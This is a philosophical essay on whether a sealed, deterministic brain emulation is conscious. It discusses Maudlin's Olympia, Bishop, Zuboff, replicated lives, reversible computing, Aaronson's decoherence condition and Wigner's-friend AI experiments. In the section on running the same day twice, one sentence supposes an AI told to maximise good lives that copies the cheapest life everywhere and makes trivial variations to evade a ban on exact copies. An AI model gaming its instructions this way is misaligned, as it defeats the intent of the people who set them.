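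Kanai and Ma make a similar comparison with a circuit that unrolls the two registers into a long chain, with a new x and a new y for every step. For any run that fits in the chain, the circuit produces the same outputs as the registers. An engineer can hold y at 1 for the whole run with one clamp on the register, but would need a separate clamp for every step of the chain. The two machines therefore have different inner structures. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this difference matters to experience.

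### Who decides what the parts are?

Interventions help only if the parts belong to the machine itself and not to someone's description of it. Bishop and Nasuto doubt that they do. They describe a logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". The gate's physical behavior is the same either way, so they conclude that computation is always relative to an observer and that consciousness can't consist in it. They accept that fewer interpretations fit as a system becomes more complex.

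Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that labels depend on an observer but deny that the causal organisation beneath them does. They require any computation that matters to consciousness to stay the same when its labels change, as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the axes of the graph. The logic gate meets this requirement because one of its four input combinations gives a different output from the other three, whatever the voltages mean. Anyone can confirm this by changing the inputs.

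They also accept that a single run can be interpreted in many ways. One record of a changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for a list of share prices. But a working mechanism has many possible runs, and a description has to fit all of them. Chalmers gave much the same reason for rejecting the claim that a rock implements every finite-state automaton.

Bishop and Nasuto would reply that somebody still has to decide where one part ends and the next begins, even if the options are limited. The gate is too simple an example to settle this. The parts of Hanna's computer could be transistors, stored numbers or simulated neurons, and functionalists need a reason based on the machine itself for choosing the neurons.

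### What a functionalist has to say

To hold that isolation leaves a mind intact, a functionalist has to locate the mind in how the parts of the brain model would affect one another, since disconnecting the model doesn't change those relations. The functionalist also has to define pain by nerve signals and muscle commands inside the model's boundary, instead of by injuries and winces. Hanna's brain model could still enter that state without input, as a dreamer's brain can.

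For a functionalist who defines mental states by the machine's actual exchanges with the outside world, disconnecting Hanna from that world would end her experience, even if the computation continued exactly as before.

Functionalists who consider a system's internal workings can still disagree about whether unused rules matter. Chalmers treats the optic nerve's unused capacity to respond as some evidence of a mind, while Kanai and Ma count only components that are active in producing the actual run. By their standard, a compiler could remove the code for Hanna's silent optic nerve without weakening the case that she has a mind, because her simulated visual cortex still exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. The case for a mind without input is therefore stronger if it rests on these active internal parts than on the capacity to respond to signals that never arrive.

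Either way, whether Hanna is conscious at ten in the morning depends partly on what would have happened if somebody had changed one of her neurons, even though nobody did. Tim Maudlin objected in 1989 that switching off idle machinery could hardly remove an experience.

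## If the whole run is fixed in advance, does it matter that it is run?

At six o'clock, the tape for Hanna's sealed day holds the data for her brain and the town, along with the random digits for the noise. Nothing enters the computer after that, so the tape and the program's rules already determine what she will think at ten and what she will say to a passenger at half past four. This doesn't in itself count against her having a mind. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the biological Hanna's mornings were just as fixed, and she was still conscious. The engineers also have no known way to find out what she will say without carrying out the computation.

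Once they have done so, they can record every state the computer went through and build a much simpler device that goes through the same states in the same order. Functionalists who think Hanna was conscious during the run, but that the device isn't, have to name something the computer did that the device doesn't. Chalmers pointed to counterfactuals when he rejected Putnam's rock. Maudlin (1989) argues in *Computation and Consciousness* that counterfactuals can't make this difference.

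### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin sets out three claims that a computational theory of consciousness seems to need. The first is that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough to produce a given experience, such as a toothache. The second is that no system has that experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation. The third is that what a system experiences at any time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so an object that does nothing and touches nothing can't add or remove a toothache.

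The argument then looks for the laziest machine that could run the toothache program:

1. Klara is a Turing machine that runs the program. Her tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
2. Somebody works out which trough Klara visits at each step and puts the troughs in that order. If she visits one twice, a pipe joins two troughs so that their levels always match. She now moves steadily from left to right.
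3. A second machine, Olympia, begins as a mechanical arm with a hose. As it travels along the row, it knocks open some drains and fills some troughs, and so makes exactly the changes Klara would have made.
4. The arm would do the same whatever the troughs held, so it isn't carrying out any interesting computation.
5. The builder adds a float to each trough, already set to the level the water will have when the arm arrives. A chain runs from each float to a spare copy of Klara, which a block of wood between its gears holds frozen in the right state.
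6. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block. That copy of Klara would take over, and the arm would stop.

Suppose the program empties full troughs and fills empty ones, and the first three are full, empty and empty. Klara empties the first and fills the other two, and so does the arm. If the second trough had been full, Klara would have emptied it, while the arm would have poured in more water. The floats and the spare Klaras would correct such mistakes, so the complete Olympia does what the program requires on every tape. On the original tape, though, no float moves and every spare Klara stays frozen.

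The three claims now conflict. Olympia runs the program, so it has a toothache. Only the arm is doing anything, apart from briefly unlatching the floats, so the toothache must depend on the arm's activity. But the arm on its own performs no interesting computation, so it can't have a toothache. Maudlin keeps the claim about physical activity and concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

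Two small changes sharpen the conflict. Someone could hang a thin strip of metal between the frozen gears of each spare Klara, touching nothing. The copies would jam if released, so Olympia would no longer be running the program, although everything that actually happened would be the same. Or the chains could slowly rust until they were too weak to pull out the blocks. If the toothache depends on running the program, it would vanish at that moment while the arm carried on as before. Maudlin compares this with removing pins from a pinball table in places the ball never reaches, which changes where other shots would have gone but not what happens on this one.

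Maudlin says that, for all anyone knows, water and hoses could have toothaches, and accepts that a silicon or hydraulic brain whose parts really act on one another might be conscious. So the argument doesn't depend on troughs being an unlikely material for a mind. Maudlin is arguing against the idea that unused machinery can determine whether there is an experience now. Functionalists seem to need that idea to deal with Putnam's rock. Klein's chapter *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out that Maudlin assumes counterfactuals do rule out such rocks. A functionalist who answers Putnam this way may therefore still have no answer to Maudlin.

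### Replies from Barnes and Klein

Barnes replied in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water in Olympia's troughs doesn't cause the arm's movements, so Olympia isn't computing, with or without the spare Klaras. Hanna's sealed emulation can meet this condition without outside input, because the data on the tape at six and the signals between her simulated neurons cause what happens next.

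Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues instead that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A lump of sugar dissolves because of its own structure and the tea around it, not because of a lid that somebody might have put on the cup. Similarly, on Klein's account, idle machinery elsewhere contributes nothing to a computer's computing, so removing that machinery doesn't affect the computation.

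Klein's later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it is a Turing machine. Turing also described O-machines, which can get an answer in a single step from an "oracle" without working it out. Klein counts machines that merely replay a prepared series of changes as O-machines, even if they would have behaved like a Turing machine on another tape. Klein's reason is that the two kinds of machine have different basic operations, which one can identify by asking where an engineer could intervene. If Klein is right, someone who thinks a Turing machine could be conscious doesn't have to say the same of Olympia.

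On these replies, Hanna's emulation could still be conscious, because its inner states cause one another. The replies fit better with the views of Kanai and Ma, who already disregard idle components, than with those of Chalmers, who counts an unused optic nerve as some evidence of a mind.

Supporters of integrated information theory instead reject Maudlin's claim about activity. Maudlin imagines recording every neuron in a brain during two sessions. Between them, someone cuts a synapse that plays no part in either session, and the two recordings match exactly. Maudlin thinks researchers would surely infer the same experience both times. In integrated information theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it can fire, so cutting an unused connection could change the experience. The theory's supporters predicted this odd-sounding effect for independent reasons, and experiments that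 disable silent neurons might one day test it.

### Bishop's cup of tea

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion with ordinary objects, so the problem for functionalists may not be confined to extraordinary machines like Olympia. Putnam had claimed that a rock implements an entire automaton. Bishop makes the weaker claim that, over a limited period, any open physical system follows the trace of a program running on a known input.

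If a robot's program and sensor data are known, its run is a single list of states, and Putnam's method can match that list to the successive states of a cooling cup of tea. Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, argues that if the robot was happy purely because it went through those computational states, then the tea was happy too. Either experience is everywhere or computation isn't enough for it. Bishop finds it incredible that experience is everywhere, so he concludes that computation isn't enough. The argument applies especially easily to a sealed emulation, because it has no outside input that anyone would need to know.

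An obvious objection is that one can pair the tea with the robot only after the robot's run, once the data are known. Bishop replies that the engineers could repeat the run with the same data. They would then know everything in advance, and it is hard to see how their knowledge could affect what the robot felt.

Bishop adapts the fading qualia argument to answer Chalmers's point about counterfactuals. A robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Its program contains many instructions of the form "if the input is above zero, go to B; otherwise, go to C". The input is always 1, so engineers replace each instruction in turn with "go to B", until the robot follows a fixed sequence of steps. If the first robot saw vivid red and the last sees nothing, then removing branches that the robot never took must at some point have dimmed its experience.

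Chalmers objected that the last robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a fault in the first robot that leaves a picture of a red square stuck in its image memory. The robot would stop responding to the outside world, but its program would be unchanged and would read the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

### A trace is not an implementation

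The usual reply to Bishop is that matching a list of states isn't enough. Chalmers's definition of implementation, which Egan (2012) restates, also requires the right causal links between the states. Bishop can answer that each state of the tea does cause the next, so the reply is much stronger if it requires causal links between the parts of a system and not just between its total states.

The model neuron from the earlier example shows why. Its voltage went from −64.00 to −59.20 millivolts because a rule calculated the second figure from the first. Because the run is fixed, an engineer could replace the calculation with the instruction "write −59.20". The two programs go through the same states, but they respond differently if somebody changes the earlier voltage to −60.00. The original then gives −56.00, while the edited program still writes −59.20 because the earlier voltage no longer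 affects the later one in that program.

When engineers simplify a fixed run, deleting the code for a signal that never arrives removes something idle, but replacing a neuron's calculation with its known result removes a cause that was at work during the run. If they replaced every neuron's calculation this way, they would be left with a replay of Hanna's day. A functionalist can deny that the replay is conscious without treating unused code as important. The cup of tea is even less like a mind, because no part of it plays the role of any one neuron from moment to moment.

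This answer faces a hard case in which the engineers replace Hanna's simulated neurons with recordings one at a time. She goes on saying that the brake lights look bright red, even when half of her visual cortex is a recording. Functionalists who think replays have no experiences have to say that hers fade or suddenly stop, which is what Chalmers found hard to believe about Joe. They can point out that Joe's chips would have responded to any change, whereas the recorded half of Hanna's cortex would not, so she is not the fully rational observer that Joe was. But the recording and the original would differ only in how they would respond to changes that nobody makes and in which values cause which. Maudlin's argument applies to the first difference but not the second.

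### Zuboff's scattered brain

The same problem arises for living neurons. Maudlin summarises a thought experiment from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), in which scientists take a brain apart while keeping every neuron firing as it did before. They stretch the connections between neurons so that the brain takes up more space. This delays the signals, so they cut the connections and fit each neuron with an "impulse cartridge", which stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. The neurons no longer depend on one another, so the scientists can scatter them across the universe.

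If an experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, it survives all of this. Zuboff used that consequence to question whether the state of a person's nervous system determines what they experience. Maudlin blames a poor definition of "pattern". Neuron B fired because neuron A did in the intact brain, but after the surgery B would fire whatever A did. The neurons have also lost the roles that made one part of vision and another part of hearing, so there is no longer a pattern of activity in the sense that matters.

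The impulse cartridges are recordings, and the scattered brain is a replay made of living cells, so someone who believes that only living matter can be conscious can't dismiss it on that ground. They have to add that neurons must act on one another, which a functionalist also needs to say about simulated neurons. Maudlin thinks that Zuboff's case might even support a computational theory, since such a theory explains what the scattered brain has lost. Olympia is meant to show that the theory's requirements are still too weak, because connections that carry no signal during the run can satisfy them.

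### From a recording to pure mathematics

People who accept that a replay could be conscious find it difficult to rule out stranger cases. Aaronson describes a "Tegmarkian slippery slope", named after the physicist Max Tegmark. It runs from an accurate computer simulation of a brain to a gigantic lookup table of the brain's responses to every possible sequence of stimuli, then to a table that nobody consults, and finally to a program that exists only as mathematics. The blog post *Mathematical Consciousness* describes a similar series that uses recordings. A computer reads the brain's states from a disk, then a person writes them on paper, and finally there is only a number that nobody has written down.

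For a brain in contact with the world, a recording and a lookup table are very different. If an interviewer can type 1,000 characters, choosing each from 30 symbols, there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, possible messages, and the table needs an entry for every one. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A sealed emulation has no outside input, so a table of its responses needs just one entry, the record of the day. The table and the recording are then no longer separate steps in the slippery-slope argument.

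| Version of Hanna's sealed day | What happens | Who refuses to go this far, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Each state produces the next | Seth: there is no living metabolism. Maudlin: running a program is not enough, though the right active causes might be |
| A machine replays the record | Stored states appear in order | Chalmers, Kanai and Ma: the states no longer produce one another as the brain's did |
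| The record sits unread | Nothing | Anyone who thinks experience needs physical activity |
| Nobody makes a record | Nothing, and there is no physical object | Anyone who thinks a mind has to exist physically |

According to Aaronson, Tegmark sees no reason to draw a line anywhere and asks why it should matter whether a simulation is physical at all. Aaronson adds that the digits of π presumably encode endless descriptions of each person's life, but that even most scientifically minded people refuse to accept that they might be "living in π".

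The best place to draw the line seems to be between running the program and replaying the record, because only in a run does each state produce the next. This also explains why an unread disk and an abstract number don't qualify. Someone who thinks that only the sequence of states matters would find it harder to exclude the disk, which contains the whole sequence spread out in space. They would have to explain why the states need to occur one after another. They could require activity, but a machine that turns the pages of a printed record is also active.

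Aaronson suggests that anyone who requires a mind to exist physically has already added a condition beyond the mathematics of the program, and so could add another, such as leaving irreversible traces in the world. Even a running emulation might not meet that second condition.

### Running the same day twice

The computer must have already run Hanna's day for a replay of it to exist, unless the record came about by an accident as unlikely as Swampman. So if her first run was conscious, the experiences have already happened once. Even someone who has no doubts about emulation can ask whether a repeat would add anything, because the engineers could run the whole program again from the same tape.

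Kent asks how much such a repeat would be worth. He imagines that Alice and several other people, all aged 21, are about to die of a disease that has spared their brains, and that there is time to scan them. Engineers can run Alice's emulated life N times, or N different people's lives once each, either at the same time on many computers or in sequence on one. The emulations are isolated and deterministic, and any random numbers come from the same prepared list each time, so all of Alice's lives are identical and none includes any knowledge of the others.

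If each life has value V and values add up, running Alice N times is worth N × V, the same as running N different people once each. Running Alice N times would then be the better choice, because it needs only one scan. Kent contrasts this with two other views. Under "replication futility", all of Alice's runs together are worth only V. Under "replication inferiority", they are worth less than N different lives, though perhaps more than one. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people.

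One can believe in replication futility for two reasons. The repeats might have experiences of their own that add nothing of value, as a second printing adds nothing to a novel. Or there might be only one set of experiences, however many computers are running. Kent points out that the second reason fits the view that consciousness depends only on information processing, since the number of copies is then just a physical detail. It is also hard to say what counts as one copy. If somebody split every wire in a computer lengthwise, the machine could count as two computers doing the same thing. Aaronson raises a similar puzzle about a computer that runs each step three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors.

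Small differences between the runs don't remove the problem. If one pixel in Alice's visual field is briefly a slightly different shade in the second run, it would be strange if that turned a worthless repeat into a whole new life. Kent concludes that if exact repeats add nothing, near repeats can add very little. This could matter in practice if an AI were told to create as many good lives as possible. It might find the life that takes the fewest resources to simulate and run it everywhere, and if its instructions excluded exact copies, it might make trivial variations instead.

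Nick Bostrom, in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one shared between them. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere. If identical experiences counted only once, hurting someone would then add no suffering to the world, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Bostrom considers this a good reason to reject the view that they count only once. He suggests that the amount of experience could be a fraction, such as one and a half, in cases like the divided wires, where there is no clear answer to whether there is one computer or two.

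This argument is persuasive about value, since few people would excuse cruelty because of a distant duplicate. It is less decisive about how many experiences there are, because the moral conclusion could be false for some other reason. But if Bostrom is right, running Hanna's program a second time matters, even though it can't produce a thought she hasn't had before.

### Müller's closed simulations

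The physicist Markus Müller goes further than Kent and argues that even the first run makes no difference to whether an observer exists. *Law without law* (Müller 2019) proposes a theory that starts from observers instead of an external world. In this theory, an observer is a state, which is a string of binary digits containing everything the observer remembers and perceives. The chance of moving from state x to state y, written P(y|x), depends only on those strings, and it is higher when y is easier to describe given x. Because strings are abstract, starting or stopping a simulation can't create or destroy an observer.

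Müller illustrates this with Alice, a simulated guinea pig. In state x she is happily eating cabbage, and the program is about to put her into state y, in which she suffers. Müller calls a simulation closed if it takes in no data from outside while it runs. At first, what happens to the simulated Alice may have little to do with what any observer is likely to experience. After a long enough run the two agree, and P(y|x), the probability that an observer in state x will next be in state y, is high. But it is high because the simulated world is a simple mathematical process that leads from x to y, and the process would lead there even if nobody ran the simulation. In Müller's words, a closed simulation "merely displays the world which is simulated", much as a documentary shows a war without harming the soldiers in it.

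Once somebody starts talking to Alice, the simulation is open, meaning that outside events help determine her next states. Cruelty towards her can then increase the chance that an observer suffers. Müller advises people not to talk to a simulation, and to be nice to it if they do. Most arguments about isolation are about whether cutting the cable would end Hanna's experiences, but on Müller's view it would mainly end the engineers' influence over them.

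All of this depends on Müller's postulate about probability, which few people would accept just because of what it implies for simulations. Müller also says that the theory is about what observers will see next, and not directly about consciousness. It may not apply well to Hanna either, because the argument about closed simulations requires the simulated world to be simple to describe. A sealed emulation begins with a scan of a brain that the real world shaped for decades, so the shortest description of her day might have to include much of the world outside the computer.

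## Must a conscious system leave physical traces on its surroundings?

Even in Hanna's sealed run, heat from the computer carries a faint record of the processors' activity into the surrounding air. A physically closed run would have to leave no such record.

### Computing without heat

A computer that erases information has to give off some heat, however well engineers build it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

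E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Erasure turns two possible states of the memory into one, and the surroundings have to absorb the lost difference. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. An emulation that erased 10^18 bits a second would therefore give off at least 3 milliwatts. Over Hanna's seventeen hours that comes to 176 joules, enough to warm a glass of water by about a fifth of a degree. Real supercomputers use megawatts, so almost none of their heat comes from this limit.

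A machine can avoid even the minimum by never erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again undoes the step.

The drawback is that leftover bits pile up. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, estimate that a human-level AI might need 10^19 logic gates a second. With one extra bit per gate, a day like Hanna's would produce about 6 × 10^23 leftover bits, and resetting them would release the heat after all. Charles Bennett found that the computer can avoid this by working in stages, saving each result and then running the stage backwards to clear its workspace. This takes more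 steps but far less memory.

Quantum computers work by reversible steps, and they also need shielding, because any leak of information about the computation spoils it. In practice they still produce heat, since the equipment that corrects their errors keeps measuring and resetting parts of the machine. But that heat would carry information about the errors, not about what Hanna was thinking.

Most functionalists have no obvious reason to care whether a conscious system leaves physical traces on its surroundings. In a reversible machine, each state of Hanna's brain model still produces the next, and nothing in the model is affected by whether heat leaves the building.

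### Aaronson's condition

Aaronson's 2014 talk gives a possible reason to think physical traces matter to consciousness. It starts with decoherence, the process by which quantum effects disappear from everyday objects. Quantum mechanics gives each possible state of a system an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of finding the system in that state. An atom can have amplitudes for being on the left and on the right at once, and the two can reinforce or cancel each other, which physicists call interference. When air molecules bounce off the atom, they pick up information about where it is, and the interference fades. If each collision leaves nine tenths of the interference, 100 collisions leave 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. To restore it, somebody would have to collect every molecule and reverse its motion exactly.

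Aaronson accepts that consciousness is a property of suitably organised matter, whatever it's made of, but suggests that a conscious system must also constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into stable large-scale records, as an intrinsic part of how it works. This doesn't imply that the brain is a quantum computer or that consciousness causes decoherence, which goes on all the time in stars and asteroids. Meeting the requirement wouldn't be enough to make a system conscious. Aaronson admits he has no convincing argument for the requirement from first principles, but it is appealing because it would settle several puzzles at once.

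As it stands, the requirement looks far too easy to meet. Any laptop gives off heat, and nobody could undo every physical effect of moving a stapler. Aaronson therefore adds the idea of a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has one if an outsider could obtain a large-scale description of it without destroying it, and that description predicts its behaviour very accurately while treating quantum uncertainty as random noise with known odds. A Geiger counter amplifies single atomic events into audible clicks, but it has such a layer because anyone can build a second counter that clicks with the same probabilities.

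An ordinary digital emulation has one too. Engineers can read every simulated voltage in Hanna's brain model without harming it and copy the numbers to a second computer. The two emulations will then behave identically, provided both machines use the same random digits. The transistors release heat irreversibly, but this has no effect on which thoughts come next. Adding a quantum random number generator wouldn't make the emulation meet the condition, because the generator's odds are known. On this view Hanna's emulation fails the condition even when it is connected to the outside world, so the condition rules out much more than physically closed runs.

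Nobody knows whether a living brain has an abstraction layer. If microscopic robots one day made it possible to copy people's brains harmlessly and then predict what those people did, Aaronson would give up the proposal, since people are clearly conscious. The emulation Sandberg and Bostrom planned wouldn't refute the proposal even if it succeeded, because their scan destroys the brain. Aaronson also allows that a machine could be conscious if microscopic accidents affected its parts as they affect neurons. No two of these machines would be exactly alike, and a factory couldn't make copies of them.

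A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that an unconscious emulation of someone interested in consciousness would still insist it had experiences, so people's reasons for believing they are conscious would have nothing to do with being conscious. Aaronson replied that a crude chatbot can make the same claim, and that running a second copy of the emulation would expose it as a machine, much as a silly question exposes a chatbot. But the second copy would only show that the emulation is predictable. Chalmers's replacement argument also applies. If surgeons replaced Hanna's neurons with chips that had the same odds of firing but used a well-understood source of noise, Aaronson's view implies that her experience would have to fade or stop during the surgery.

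### Cases the condition would settle

Suppose a quantum computer simulates Hanna's day from six until eleven, then runs the simulation backwards until its memory is just as it was at six. Engineers have a practical reason to do this, which is called uncomputing, because leftover data prevents interference. Aaronson asks whether Hanna would have the same experiences a second time, have them in some reversed form, or have none at all, given that the whole procedure amounts to doing nothing. She couldn't tell anyone, because the reversal removes her memories. If a conscious system must leave physical traces on its surroundings, she isn't conscious in either direction, because the computer can only reverse the simulation if error correction keeps her from decohering and so from leaving such traces.

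Aaronson defends the moral side of this verdict by asking what it would mean to kill or torture something if one could restore it from a backup or reverse what one had done. Reversibility does change what killing means, but it is less clear that it changes what pain is. If Hanna catches her finger in the bus door at nine, reversing the event afterwards would prevent any later harm, but it would leave open whether her finger hurt at nine.

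Forgotten pain in humans still leaves physical traces, so it doesn't refute the proposal. Aaronson imagines a supernova that destroys an inhabited planet and everything its people made. Light from the planet would still be travelling outwards, though too faint for anyone to read, so on this view the inhabitants' joys and sufferings were real. Undoing Hanna's day, by contrast, would leave no trace of it, even in principle.

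The "Vaidman brain" is stranger. It adapts a thought experiment about finding out whether a package contains a bomb while almost never setting the bomb off. Suppose engineers want a yes or no answer from Hanna:

1. They put the computer into a superposition in which it runs her program with amplitude 1/1,000 and otherwise leaves the program idle.
2. They repeat this 1,000 times, arranged so that if her answer is no, the amplitude for running builds up from one round to the next.
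3. If her answer is yes, it can't build up. The probability that her program runs is then only (1/1,000)² in each round, or 1/1,000 in total.
4. At the end they check whether the amplitude built up, and so learn her answer.

If the simulated person would say yes, the engineers find out even though her program had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of running. One reader proposed using this method to test whether a plan would hurt people, without hurting the simulated people in the test. Aaronson asked who would decide how small the probability had to be, and whether a thousand low-probability runs might be worse than one ordinary run. These questions don't arise if consciousness requires decoherence, because a program that engineers can query in this way never decoheres and so isn't conscious.

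A Boltzmann brain is a brain with false memories that forms by chance out of nearly empty space and usually lasts for a single thought. If the universe goes on forever in a suitable state, there will be infinitely many of them, and anyone might seem more likely to be one than to be an ordinary person. On Aaronson's view they aren't conscious, so no conscious person could be one. The physicists Boddy, Carroll and Pollack reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argued that the late universe would stay in one unchanging quantum state with nothing to measure it, so a small amplitude for a brain would be no reason to say that a brain sometimes exists.

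The condition also resolves the puzzle about a computer that runs each step three times, which would produce three minds only if the runs were tied to different sets of decoherence events.

### Boxes, photons and mirrors

Some physicists at the talk objected that irreversible decoherence may not exist. If a boundary that reflects everything surrounded the solar system, as in anti-de Sitter space, everything inside would eventually return to earlier states, and by the proposed standard nobody inside would ever have been conscious. Aaronson replied that our universe seems to be expanding in a way that carries some light permanently out of reach, so records of what people do are unrecoverable. If cosmologists found otherwise, that would show that the proposal was wrong, not that nobody had ever been conscious.

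This reply means that knowing whether something is conscious today might require knowing what happens to its traces billions of years from now. Aaronson accepts this, and argues that it doesn't let the future influence the past, since consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the basic laws of physics. Still, it is hard to believe that Hanna's headache at ten depends on where some photons end up. Maudlin found it implausible that an experience could depend on idle machinery nearby, and here it would depend on events that haven't happened yet. A weaker condition would require only that a system shed heat and information into its surroundings while it runs, whatever happens to them later. This would avoid dependence on the far future, but Hanna could then be conscious on a day that the engineers later undid.

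A blog reader asked about a quantum computer that is perfectly closed until a single photon escapes. It would be odd if that photon made the machine conscious. Aaronson answered that decoherence alone isn't enough for consciousness, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter. He didn't say how much would be enough. When another reader suggested treating the condition as a matter of degree, he called that a fair reaction.

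The same reader then proposed a case in which enough photons to satisfy the condition leave through a channel with a mirror at the end. A radioactive source determines whether the mirror reflects them back, restoring reversibility, or lets them escape into space. Aaronson called this the hardest question so far and answered that the machine is probably unconscious either way, because somebody could have restored reversibility even if nobody did.

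That answer changes the condition from what happens to the photons to what could have happened to them, so it relies on the kind of counterfactual that Maudlin rejected. As Aaronson spelled out, it also implies that if aliens could enclose the Earth in a perfectly reflecting boundary without first taking anybody's brain apart, then either nobody on Earth is conscious or the proposal is false. He doubted that they could, because ordinary mirrors would fall apart or leak long before anything inside reversed itself, and he invited readers to check this with a calculation.

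Several people at the talk preferred a relative version, in which a system counts as conscious only from the standpoint of those who can't copy, predict or rewind it. Aaronson was content with that. On this version, the engineers, who have a backup of Hanna, shouldn't regard her as conscious, but a simulated passenger on her bus should. This may be a sensible rule about how to treat others, and Aaronson suspects that the question of who is conscious belongs with questions about what to value. But the rule doesn't settle whether Hanna feels anything when the door closes on her finger, since the answer can hardly depend on who is judging her.

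### A thinking observer inside a quantum computer

Wiseman and colleagues propose to build almost exactly the kind of machine that Aaronson's condition excludes, and to treat its thoughts as real events. They start from a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and sees one definite result. From outside, Wigner applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory and gets a superposition of a friend who saw one result and a friend who saw another.

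In the proposed experiment the friend is Quall-E, a human-level AI on a quantum computer:

1. People talk to Quall-E while the computer runs normally, until they are satisfied that it thinks as well as they do.
2. Quall-E and a distant person, Bob, each receive one of a pair of entangled particles, whose measured properties are linked more closely than ordinary physics allows.
3. Quall-E observes its particle, thinks about the result and sends a message to Alice. Nothing else leaves the computer.
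4. Alice chooses at random. She either reads the message and records the result as her own, or returns it unread, has the computer run backwards, and measures the particle herself in a different way.
5. Bob also chooses between two measurements. They repeat the whole procedure many times.

Score every result as +1 or −1, and let ⟨A1B2⟩ be the average of Alice's result times Bob's when she makes her first choice and he makes his second. If Quall-E's thought had one definite value in every run, and nobody's choice affected distant events, then

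−⟨A1B1⟩ + ⟨A1B2⟩ − ⟨A2B1⟩ − ⟨A2B2⟩ ≤ 2

Quantum theory predicts that the sum can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Wiseman and colleagues therefore prove that six assumptions can't all be true, and for each one they name an approach to quantum theory that rejects it:

| Assumption | What it means | Approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A random choice is linked only to events it could still influence | Hidden-variable theories |
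| Physical Supervenience | A thought depends on physical events in a particular place | A version of many worlds with non-physical minds |
| Ego Absolutism | My own thoughts are real, and not only relative to some world or observer | Everett's many worlds and other relative views |
| Friendliness | If a system shows intelligence like mine, its thoughts are as real as mine | Theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously |
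| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run one | Penrose's theory |
| Quantum computing | Very large, fast quantum computers are possible | Theories in which thinking causes collapse |

Someone who accepts Aaronson's condition could reject Friendliness and say that Quall-E has no conscious thoughts during the closed part of the run. But Wiseman and colleagues deliberately write about thoughts and not experiences, so one could also hold that Quall-E thinks without feeling anything. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that thoughts can be separated from experiences in this way. He argues that the reasons for considering Quall-E's thoughts as real as a person's apply only if Quall-E is conscious. He adds that the proof needs a further assumption, because the number of thinking agents might change during the experiment.

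The two proposals also lead to different treatment of the machine. Wiseman and colleagues worry that Quall-E might object to losing a second of its life, or might fear that the reversal would be unpleasant or would replace it with someone new. They would need its consent, and might have to let it withdraw during any run. On Aaronson's view, the machine would not be conscious, so they would not need its consent.

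### Work on the experiment since 2022

*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) places the experiment in science fiction for the foreseeable future. Wiseman and colleagues estimate that Quall-E would need about 3 × 10^19 error-corrected quantum bits, or qubits, and would take almost 600 years to think what a person thinks in a second. They describe possible improvements that could together make it ten billion times faster, but even then it would be physically closed for only about two seconds at a time.

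Much simpler observers are already possible. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran four tiny agents on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest stores one measurement result and uses it to switch another qubit on or off. The most complex has two qubits of memory and bets either a quarter or three quarters of a unit on its next observation, depending on what it saw before. In the runs where Alice chose the second option, the computer undid everything the agent had done. All four agents exceeded the limit of 2, the simplest by 0.47 and the betting agent by 0.31, out of a possible 0.83. The more complicated circuits exceeded it by less because they were more exposed to noise.

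These results show that a machine can record an observation, act on it and then have the whole episode undone. They don't rule out definite thoughts, because few people would say that two qubits think. Alice's and Bob's parts also sat on the same chip, so the experiment couldn't exclude ordinary influences between them.

A reply from May 2026, *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, points out that the theorem covers only systems on which someone can perform every possible quantum operation, and that one can deny that a given system is like this without contradicting quantum theory. That would allow a real difference between Hanna, whose brain nobody may ever be able to run backwards, and her physically closed emulation, but it wouldn't show that the difference has anything to do with experience.

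*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2026) describes a comparable case that needs no quantum mechanics, in which a person called Freya is duplicated. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one, and each notices the colour. Then both fall asleep, lose those memories and merge back into a single Freya. Müller uses such cases to question whether there is always a single fact about what an observer saw, and says that the argument isn't about the felt quality of experience. But the case suggests a different way to think about Hanna's undone day. There is no single colour that Freya saw, yet each copy saw one, so the lack of a single lasting record doesn't imply that nobody experienced anything. Aaronson could answer that the rooms would still hold physical traces of both copies, whereas a perfect reversal would remove such traces.

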